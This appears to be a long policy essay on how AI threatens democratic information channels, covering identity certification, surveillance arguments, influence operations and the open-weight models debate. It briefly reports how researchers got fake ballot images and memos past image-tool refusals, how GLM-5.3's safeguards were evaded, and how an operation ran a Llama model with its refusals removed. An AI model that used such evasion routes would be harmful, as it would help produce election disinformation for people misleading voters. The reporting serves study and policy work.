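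If people come to believe only information that has a certificate, whoever issues the certificates becomes powerful. This could happen even if voters never asked for a strong leader and the certificates worked well.

Remedies for flooding often depend on checking that participants are real people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues favour online consultations in which people vote on short statements instead of writing letters, and software looks for statements that opposing groups both support. Sending more text gains nothing in such a system, but fake participants could still vote, so somebody has to verify each one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also warn that a flooded agency may seek rules that in effect suspend its duty to respond to the public. Its officials would then have more freedom to choose whom to hear.

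A single owner can change what a verification mark means for everyone who relies on it, as happened at Twitter. The company used to choose which accounts got a blue tick, which showed that an account belonged to the person or organisation it named. In November 2022, soon after Musk bought the company, it began selling ticks for $8 a month. A fake account with a tick then announced that the drug company Eli Lilly was giving away insulin.

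AI companies may also profit from the doubt that their products create. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded the company behind World, a project that scans people's irises to certify that they are human. He could gain both from products that create doubt and from a service meant to reduce it, though this doesn't show that anyone wants the confusion to continue.

States can make identity checks compulsory. From 2007, South Korea required people to prove their identity before posting on its largest websites. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services, and in 2012 the country's constitutional court struck the law down. The case shows that storing identities centrally creates new dangers, but also that a working court can take away a state's power to require identity checks.

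Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, worries that a few companies already control cloud computing, search, app stores and the main social networks. AI adds control over which answers people see and how those answers frame a question. He puts the chance that AI will do democracy more good than harm at "effectively zero". That goes well beyond the evidence, especially since he accepts that some open models give users real control. His comparison with the internet is more useful. A few platforms came to dominate the internet, but nobody owned the protocols that connect computers, so critics could still publish elsewhere.

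A verification system could preserve the same freedom to leave. Content Credentials, a standard backed by Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others, attaches a signed record of origin and edits to an image. Many organisations can sign images, so no single one decides what is genuine. But software still needs a list of signers to trust, and whoever keeps the list can exclude a small newspaper or a witness with an old phone.

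Website security has worked this way for decades. A browser accepts a site's claim to be a particular bank because a certifier on the browser's list has vouched for it. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certifier, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it was bankrupt within weeks. A certifier that fails can therefore lose its power quickly, but in this case a handful of browser makers made the decision.

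Privacy-preserving designs solve a different problem. The cryptographer David Chaum showed in the early 1980s how an office could sign a token without seeing it. Applied to proof of personhood, the method would work roughly as follows:

1. A person's phone creates a long random number and disguises it.
2. An office checks that the person is real and has not already received a token, then signs the disguised number.
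3. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number that the office has never seen.
4. A forum checks the signature and refuses any number that somebody has already used there.

The forum learns that a real person is posting but not who it is, and the office can't find out later what that person posted. This would protect a tenant who complains about a landlord, but it wouldn't stop the office from refusing a token to a refugee without papers, or from secretly signing a million tokens for its own accounts. Because nobody can trace the tokens, the fake ones would look like the rest. Outside auditors could catch a fraud that large by comparing the number of tokens with the population, but they might miss a few thousand fake tokens.

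Using several offices would prevent any one of them from shutting a person out, but the offices would still need shared rules. If five offices each issue tokens and don't compare records, one person can collect five tokens. The offices would need a common way to detect duplicates, and somebody would have to run it and hear appeals from people it wrongly rejected.

A certifier does not concentrate power in the sense used here if a court can overrule it and users can replace it. A single compulsory identity system might concentrate power if people needed it to vote, publish and complain about the system itself.

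### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

Governments might also concentrate power deliberately, to control what people do with dangerous technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives the best-known argument for why they might need to. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Threats of punishment would not deter all of them, so governments would have to catch them before they acted.

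Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The hypothesis assumes that, as today, states can't reliably prevent individuals from carrying out forbidden acts, no global authority can make states cooperate, and people have very varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

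In Bostrom's example of extreme prevention, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would monitor the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. Monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 a person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He notes that such a system could help despots or enforce the views of an intolerant majority, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should build it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

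The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving in this direction. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or the like. He also worries that policies designed around unlikely extreme cases will turn out badly.

Even if Bostrom is right about bombs, the argument doesn't apply well to floods and fakes. He has a separate category for harms that build up from many small acts, each of which benefits the person who does it. His example is a much worse version of global warming. The ten groups in the contest model fit this category, since each sent 45,000 submissions because the others did. Appeals to conscience would probably achieve little, since Bostrom suggests that a gain of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt half the population into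 a harmful act.

But he argues that harms of this kind usually don't require more surveillance. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, the authorities can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape. The same is true of most epistemic damage. Missing one fake comment changes almost nothing, unlike missing a bomb that destroys a city. An agency can rerun a consultation, a newspaper can correct a story, and Costello and colleagues found that a later conversation could undo a conspiracy belief that a chatbot had strengthened.

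Bostrom does say, however, that more surveillance might be necessary if harmful acts are very hard to observe, and AI-written text is hard to detect, especially when someone produces it on a private computer. A few epistemic harms are also sudden and hard to reverse, such as those from a convincing fake released just before an election. These are reasons for targeted measures, such as quick access to original recordings, but they fall far short of justifying a camera on everyone.

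Governments may still restrict people for bad reasons, and a leader who wants to monitor critics could use AI fakes as an excuse. However, gradual damage may not create the public support needed for drastic measures. Bostrom thinks people would accept such measures after several cities were destroyed, but might never find the will to act if a danger gave no such obvious warning.

Romania responded drastically to alleged online manipulation in December 2024, when its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election two days before the runoff. Intelligence reports had alleged a coordinated online campaign for Călin Georgescu, the far-right candidate who had come first. Georgescu called the annulment a coup, and the authorities later barred him from standing. The country voted again in May 2025 and elected Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. The judges had used an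 extraordinary power and may have made distrust worse, but they did not keep control of the government.

### Societies that stay stuck

A society that loses its shared trust might also stay that way for decades, with institutions too weak to govern well and nobody able to replace them. A would-be ruler needs some common knowledge too, because soldiers and officials are more likely to obey if they expect others to obey. That expectation is harder to create when any announcement might be fake. Reformers have a similar difficulty because they need a majority to agree on what has gone wrong. Elections could continue while agencies kept receiving more text than they could read.

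But confusion helps rulers already in power, as Farrell and Schneier argue, because it makes it harder for opponents to organise. Distrust may therefore make power harder to seize, and harder to challenge once someone has it. Peru is the closest example of a stuck society, but a loss of shared information did not cause its troubles.

It is hard to prove the strong form with any such country, because someone who thinks disorder always ends in dictatorship can say that the dictator has not arrived yet. A fair test would need a time limit, such as thirty years, and ChatGPT has been available for only four.

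Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* helps explain why dispersed power can leave a society deadlocked. It criticises proposals to give local communities control of AI, because someone still has to set common standards and settle disputes between them. Without common rules, an organised minority can also take over a meeting meant to represent everyone.

Its favourable examples come from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and water. Many of the arrangements she studied failed. In the ones that lasted, the people who used a resource also governed it, watched one another and had more than one way to enforce the rules. Farmers near Valencia, in Spain, share out irrigation water within each canal. A tribunal that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries settles disputes between their communities, and it has real authority,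 but only over water.

Ostrom's work shows that order does not require a single ruler and that dispersed power can last under limited common rules, but not that a society which has lost its shared facts could agree on such rules. The farmers depend on the water they share and can see when a neighbour takes too much. The owner of a YouTube channel that carries made-up stories of arrests loses nothing when British voters become confused, and may live in another country. A tribunal also needs evidence that both sides accept, and widespread fakes could remove it.

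Cosmos Institute also draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, who thought that if the associations between the state and the citizen disappeared, the state would take their place. On that view, a stuck society is unlikely to last. That prediction is reasonable for a state that still works, but a state whose own agencies are overwhelmed may be unable to replace those associations.

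### Why the order of events matters

If a flood of AI-written comments leads to a dictatorship years later, only the strong form fails. The later dictator did not cause the earlier harm, because a resident whose objection went unread in the first year had already lost a say in the decision. But if the future dictator paid for the flood to discredit the agency, someone was seeking concentrated power from the start, and the case no longer supports even the weak form.

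The difference affects what governments should do. Imagine a large number of democracies that are stuck in this way. Each year, 2 per cent of those still stuck fall to a ruler and 3 per cent recover. The table shows what share would have fallen, recovered or remained stuck after thirty years, and how two policies would change the result. The rates are only illustrative, and the percentages are rounded.

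| Policy | Under a ruler | Recovered | Still stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 31% | 47% | 21% |
| Halve the yearly chance of a takeover | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Double the yearly chance of recovery | 23% | 69% | 8% |

In this example, guarding against takeovers, such as by strengthening courts, prevents more dictatorships than repairing public channels does, but it leaves more countries stuck. Repair still prevents some dictatorships, because fewer countries stay weak long enough for someone to take over. A government would miss much of the benefit of repair if it cared only about coups, and would be less protected against a coup if it cared only about floods.

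Some repairs, such as a compulsory identity system, could make a takeover easier. Bostrom worries that a new weapon could leave only hours to respond, so any surveillance system would have to exist beforehand. Floods of AI-generated content and fakes usually allow more time. A legislature can try a narrow identity check in one agency, let independent bodies audit it, and make it expire unless legislators vote to renew it. Legislators will probably find it easier to agree on those limits before a disputed election than after one, when the people in office may have the most to gain from leaving them out.

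## How much of the harm depends on open model weights?

To reduce fakes and floods of AI-generated content, a government might try to stop developers from publishing model weights. This would help only with harms that people could not cause just as easily through a company's service or with older software. A release's *marginal risk* is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

The best-known method for estimating it comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They based it on threat modelling in computer security, and it has six steps:

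1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Work out how much of this harm people already cause without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences, such as spam filters and laws, deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt to the added harm.
6. State the assumptions, and what remains uncertain.

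Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. Using open models to find security flaws in software added little risk in 2024, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. Open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images. People had long made these with Photoshop, but someone can now adapt an open model to depict a particular person, after which using it takes little skill and only a laptop or phone.

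They also checked seven earlier studies of the dangers of open models and found that six were incomplete. The one on disinformation covered neither existing defences nor evidence of added harm. It therefore could not show that open models had increased the risk, but that doesn't mean the risk is small.

The answer also depends on what open models are compared with. Suppose 1,000 convincing fakes would appear during a campaign if people had only closed models and older software, and 1,150 if they also had open models. Open models as a group then add 150. A developer deciding whether to publish one more model would compare it with the open models people already have, and might find that it adds only ten. Both figures are correct, but fifteen developers could each add ten fakes, a number that looks harmless on its own, and together account for all 150.

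### Do closed services already supply the means?

Making convincing fake images mostly doesn't require open model weights, since every tool in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests produced some. One image showed a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, and another showed a raid on a voter registration drive.

Some tools produced only part of what the researchers wanted, but the researchers easily got round this. When they requested a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway, a video and image service, drew the scene with ordinary post instead. They then gave the picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to replace the post with ballots, which it did. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark saying it was fictional, but a faster version removed the watermark on request. According to Ahmed, OpenAI had closed that gap by October.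 The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* had already found in 2024 that leading image tools produced election disinformation in 41 per cent of tests.

Closed services refuse some requests. In the month before the 2024 American election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the two main parties' candidates, according to Greene et al. (2025). Many of those requests were probably harmless, and anyone refused by one service can try another, so the number of fakes prevented must be much lower. A party committee that wants a fake speech by its opponent can also afford to hire an actor or an editor. The added risk from open models is clearest for sexual images of politicians. These could discourage people from standing for office, which would harm democracy even if no voter believed the images were real.

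Comment floods depend even less on open weights. A closed model will write a polite objection for anyone, and a student sent the FCC 7.7 million comments in 2017 without using a language model. The company that runs a closed model may notice an account that produces comments in bulk. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers a comment-spamming operation that apparently came from the Philippines. But a firm that sells letter-writing tools to advocacy groups looks like any other business customer.

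Open models could still make floods larger by lowering the price per submission. In the earlier contest model, halving the price from two cents to one would double the flood to 900,000 submissions and halve the share that staff could read, to about 0.1 per cent. But most of the damage came from the fall from $20 to two cents, and closed services are already cheap enough to cause that damage.

AI personas are a harder case. Operators can run them through closed services. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts linked to China that used ChatGPT to create posts by invented people, some of them supposedly Chinese immigrants in the United States. The accounts' operators also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Part of the campaign criticised the building of American data centres. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese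 operation that used ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI found it ironic that the operators had used American AI rather than Chinese models, but could not explain the choice.

A post by an invented gardener may look ordinary to readers, but an AI company can see from its records that the same customer also writes as a veteran and a student. An operator who runs an open model privately leaves no such records. Open models therefore remove this way of detecting personas, though social media platforms can still look for accounts that share a device or act together.

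Open weights matter least when citizens use AI lawfully for themselves. Most people who ask a chatbot to help with a court complaint or a planning objection would carry on using closed services if every open model disappeared. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in terms of deliberate misuse, which excludes this harm. But applying the same steps to it shows that open weights contribute close to nothing. This matters because lawful mass use is the clearest case of damage without anyone seeking power.

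### What a company can see and stop

OpenAI's misuse reports show what a company gains from being able to monitor its users and close their accounts. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert operations whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI had closed.

One was an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and offered their articles on the US-Iran conflict to real publications. About a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized, ran nearly 100 of the articles, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though follower counts don't measure how many people read the articles. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies.

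Closed access did not stop these operators from using AI. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and help write the pitches to editors, and the first article appeared fifteen months before OpenAI announced the ban. An open model could have done the same work, but with ChatGPT, OpenAI eventually noticed and could then close the accounts and tell the authorities.

The other operation was Russian and used an invented woman called Mia Clark to run a fake research organisation in Latin America. The organisation's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators had ChatGPT write some forged documents and scripts for audio recordings, but they mainly used it to write reports to their superiors. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI usually did not see them use its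 models to make campaign material.

Those internal reports revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators had reason to exaggerate their success to their bosses, but some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

In a similar case, ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person had also asked it to edit status reports, which revealed to OpenAI a much larger effort to suppress dissent. If these operators had edited their reports with a private copy of an open model, OpenAI would not have seen them.

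Closing an account doesn't end an operation, however. OpenAI doesn't offer its service in Russia or Iran, but operators in both countries used VPNs to hide their location. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes another Iranian operation that lost its accounts in August 2024 and had returned by the following June. Operators also spread their work across several companies, so each company may see only part of a campaign. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), one operator from Russia used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

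OpenAI's reports also can't show how many operators run their own models. Suppose there are 100 influence operations, 60 of which use ChatGPT and 40 of which use private copies of open models. OpenAI can only catch the 60 that use ChatGPT. If it catches half of them, it will report 30, and it would still report 30 if 400 operations used private copies instead of 40. A long list of abuses of closed models is therefore good evidence that closed models are useful to propagandists, but it doesn't show how many prefer open ones.

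In its October report, OpenAI wrote that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. If AI of any kind added little to these campaigns, open weights could not have added much either.

### An operation with its own models

CopyCop is the best-documented influence operation that runs open-weight models. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the cybersecurity company Recorded Future attributes the operation's websites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. The company says he has support from a Russian think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which reportedly helped pay for the servers. Recorded Future thinks CopyCop uses one of two versions of a small Llama 3 model from Meta that other people had already altered to remove its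 refusals and published for anyone to download.

CopyCop's operators set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. Most imitated local news outlets in countries such as the United States, France and Germany, while others posed as political parties or fact-checkers. The model rewrites real news articles to favour Russia, and these articles make the sites look active. The operators then publish fabricated stories on some of the sites, and friendly influencers spread them on social media.

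The rewritten articles seem to have done little by themselves. CopyCop was already publishing more than 19,000 articles a month in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. But in June 2024, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* found that its new AI-written content got little or no circulation on social media, and that people had probably written the stories aimed at particular targets. Of the 35 new sites aimed at Americans that Recorded Future examined in 2025, only six had carried an original false story or received any mention on social media.

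The fabricated stories did much better. Many relied on deepfake videos, forged documents or interviews with fake whistleblowers. Researchers often rate the reach of such operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category One, an operation stays on one platform and among its own followers. By Category Four, it has reached mainstream news media, and in Category Five, celebrities or other prominent people have spread it. The table compares CopyCop with four operations that used ChatGPT. The last of them, Newstop Africa, is part of the Russian operation that wrote prompts for other firms' video models.

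| Operation | AI model it used | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCop (Russia) | Its own copies of Llama 3 | Regularly Category Three or Four, and Category Five in the past |
| Fake research organisation (Russia) | ChatGPT, mostly for internal reports | Category Five |
| Seven invented journalists (Iran) | ChatGPT | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Campaign against data centres (China) | ChatGPT | Category One |
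| Newstop Africa (Russia) | ChatGPT, and apparently other firms' video models | 172 followers on X, and 63,300 views for its top TikTok video |

CopyCop reached more people than most of the others, but it also had state money and established influencers. The fake research organisation did at least as well with a closed model that it used mainly for office work. Five operations are far too few to separate the effect of the model from the effects of other factors, and none of these ratings measures whether anyone changed their mind.

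Running its own model caused problems for CopyCop. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and some of the sites published model output meant for the operators along with the news. One article began with a notice that the model could not visit external websites and would rely on information up to January 2023. Dougan complained in early 2025 that there were no very good models for spreading Russian news because the available ones had a Western bias, and he asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain them.

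These mistakes also helped reveal which models CopyCop was running. Researchers identified the models from stray text in articles, a login page on a server linked to Dougan, and computer code visible in a television interview. A more careful operator with a better model might leave none of this evidence, so the shortage of documented cases doesn't show that such operations are rare.

### How far behind are open models?

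In late 2026 most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, has measured how far some of them trail the best closed models at hacking. Its July paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

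The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models from February. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on computer networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these simulations as a closed model released in November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks, and the networks lacked the active defenders a well-protected organisation would have.

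The British institute and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was the strongest open model at hacking so far but was still far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results, and manipulation shows why. Hackers often need a better model than last year's, because defenders fix the flaws that older models can find. But a letter to an official only has to look as if a sincere citizen wrote it. GPT-3 could nearly do this in 2020, and small open models that run on a laptop now write better than GPT-3 did. Persuasion depends somewhat more on the model, but in the British experiments a small open model trained to persuade was already roughly as persuasive as a much larger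 closed one.

For most of the harms discussed here, the gap between closed and open models gives no time to prepare. A model two years behind can still fill a public consultation with varied and polite objections, although better models may write more convincingly or make fewer of the mistakes that exposed CopyCop.

Developers also cannot withdraw open models that people already have. When a company finds a new kind of misuse, it can change its closed model the same day. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people can keep the old one and share copies. Hosting websites can take a model down, and cloud companies can refuse to run it, but neither step affects a copy on somebody's own computer. A ban on new releases could therefore limit what future open models add, but it would leave in place today's capacity to produce fakes and floods of content.

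### What could change the answer

The most important change would be open models that can run a swarm of personas for months without human help. At present, someone still has to set up the accounts, get past the platforms' checks and notice when the software publishes something absurd. The developer of a closed model that did all this might notice thousands of personas working for one customer, but no AI company would be able to notice this if the model were open.

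Some identity checks use a video call or a photograph of a face. A model that could reliably impersonate a particular person on a live call would weaken these checks. A company could block its model from imitating real people, but users of an open model could remove the block.

A large advance in persuasion would also change the answer, especially if it solved the problem of getting people's attention. If a new closed model could draw uninterested voters into long conversations, its developer could limit political use while others studied the effects. If the weights of such a model were public, nobody could impose that limit on every copy.

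AISI's estimate of the lag between closed and open models matters for attacks on electoral systems, because election officials could use that time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models. An open model that could break into a voter register, or into the systems of an office that issues proof of identity, might do sudden damage that fake comments can't. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will match those jumps.

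Open weights could also become more important even if open models don't improve, because their marginal risk depends on what the alternatives allow. If every other closed service followed ChatGPT and answered requests for fake election scenes with cartoons, people who wanted realistic fakes would have to use open models. Open models would then account for most of the remaining fakes, even if the total had fallen.

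## Would restricting open weights protect democracy or endanger it?

Open weights offer some protection against concentrated power, because no company can switch off a private copy. If widely available AI can also erode democracy, governments have to weigh that protection against the harm open weights could do. If concentrated power were the only danger, publishing weights would clearly benefit democracy, and misuse would be a problem for the police or cybersecurity experts. The harm added by open weights looks fairly small so far, because closed services and older software already supply most of the means to make fakes and flood public debate. It could still outweigh the benefit if open weights protect democracy less than their defenders think.

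### The case for publishing

Open models matter most to people whose government is already dangerous. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can ask the company for them, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. Closed services also usually require a card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian rule don't have. A model on her own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein has worked for two years with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, and describes activists who have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

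These are an advocate's observations, and nobody has measured whether the tools help movements succeed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that the tools threaten the Chinese state. A Chinese activist can plan in private, but to reach many people they must use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. Private models are probably more useful where the government is hostile but controls the internet less tightly. That could include a democracy in the early stages of backsliding, where journalists and election monitors have reason to hide their plans from the ruling party.

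A recent American case supports the same argument. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. Nobody seized power, and courts can review such orders. But a single letter from the department cut off everyone who relied on those models, which it could not have done to people who held their own copies.

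In July 2026, more than 150 companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which makes an economic case for open weights. The signatories argue that open weights let many organisations compete, which keeps the gains from AI from ending up "in a few hands", and that a small number of closed models are single points of failure. They admit that modified copies are hard to trace, but think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

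Many of the signatories would profit from openness. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who runs a model, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and hundreds of start-ups build products on models they didn't have to train. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been the most prominent champion of American open models. OpenAI and Google also signed, although both make money from closed models.

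### The case for caution

Anthropic did not sign, and in September it published a study of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They conclude that GLM-5.3 makes malicious hackers considerably more capable, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

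Anthropic does not want a ban on open weights. In a July statement from the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He fears most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. That fear has little to do with whether the government publishes its weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. He also worries that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open models may be riskier here, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

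Amodei therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of authoritarian hands and to stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American models at industrial scale. He also wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagrees with the industry letter, arguing that wide access may help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where making a vaccine takes far longer than releasing a virus.

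Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models and competes with free ones. Amodei writes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but that this has never been his aim. His proposals would still burden some of Anthropic's cheapest rivals, though the tests would apply to Anthropic too.

Amodei's statement doesn't mention elections, fake comments or manipulation. He wants tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, but a model that can write 450,000 letters to a planning office could pass all of those tests. Even if governments adopted his whole programme, it would do almost nothing to stop people from flooding public offices with AI-written letters or spreading fake content.

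Concentrated power is a leading fear on both sides. Supporters of openness worry about power held by a few companies, or by a government that can give those companies orders. Amodei worries about authoritarian states. Hardly anyone in the dispute argues for or against open weights because of what ordinary users might do to public channels. Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy centre, observes that when the effects of open models are uncertain, people tend to rely on the risks and benefits they already cared about.

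### Does publishing weights disperse power?

Anyone may download an open model, but few people can run the largest ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, about the combined memory of 44 good laptops. Webster writes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A model with eight billion parameters, like the small one that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to persuade, takes up about four gigabytes when compressed the same way and fits on a single laptop.

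This difference weakens the democratic case for openness. Almost anyone can run the small model needed to produce a flood of letters. A citizens' group would need the largest models and a data centre to match what a leading company or a state can do. Publishing weights therefore spreads the ability to flood public channels more evenly than the ability to resist powerful institutions. Gladstein's argument faces the same difficulty. He says that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents activists need, though he hopes that will change soon. If it does, his case will become much stronger, while people who flood public channels will gain little.

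People who lack the hardware to run an open model can rent it from a cloud company, but that company can refuse to serve them. The analyst firm theCUBE Research also warns that an organisation that pays someone else to run its open model gives up some of the control it wanted. Still, a customer rejected by one cloud company can take the same model to another, which a customer rejected by Anthropic can't do with Claude. Being able to switch limits corporate power, even for people who will never own a server.

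Governments already use open-weight models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of national AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects in the index that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from an existing open model and another four do so for part of their work. If open weights were unavailable, the governments behind those 23 projects would have to train a model from scratch, buy access from a foreign company or go without.

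Building on a free model can create a different kind of dependence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's open models to the earlier spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment. In her account, the weights are free, but China sells the technology around them and gains from the dependence that follows. CFG, a European think tank, likewise warns that Europe would only exchange one dependence for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. Webster adds that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. Users can retrain a model to remove it, but only if they notice it and have the skill.

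Control over distribution is also less dispersed than it looks. Most people get open models from a few websites, above all Hugging Face, which Gladstein says Nvidia has acquired. If so, Nvidia both sells many of the chips that run open models and owns the best-known place to find them. That doesn't amount to power concentration as defined here, since developers can publish elsewhere and regulators can intervene, but it is a reason to doubt that Nvidia can be relied on to keep power dispersed.

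Even where openness works, it protects against only some kinds of concentration of power. It makes it harder for AI companies to dictate terms to customers, and for a government to cut off its critics' access through those companies. It does much less to prevent the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, because such a coup would rely on military systems and unreleased models. Having an older open model would not give citizens control of military drones. It might help them detect a plot or organise against one, but nobody has tested how much.

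### What a ban would have to do

A country could forbid its own developers to publish weights, forbid its companies to use foreign ones, or forbid everyone to host them, and each ban would affect different people. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (July 2026) thought the American government was certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. According to SiliconANGLE, American firms would then need a licence to use those companies' models. Amodei thinks such a measure would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The same applies to influence operations, because a Russian operator is unlikely to apply for a licence.

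A ban on hosting would restrict access more. An article in Tech Policy Press rejects the argument that only outlaws would keep banned models, noting that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images without expecting everyone to obey. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law.

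That argument is convincing for the largest models, because their users need a data centre, which is hard to hide. It is much less convincing for a four-gigabyte model that fits on a memory stick. A hosting ban would therefore work better against models that matter for serious hacking than against those good enough to write fake comments. It would also take large models away from the activists and small governments that rent servers to run them.

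American developers would probably challenge a ban in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. Whatever the courts decide, those protections make sense on democratic grounds, because an official who can refuse a licence without giving reasons could favour friendly companies.

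If one country restricted open weights, other countries would lose access without a say in the decision. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could carry out a ban and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. If the country that supplies a base model banned open weights, governments that build on that model could end up using ageing models or depending on foreign companies.

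### What governments had adopted by December 2026

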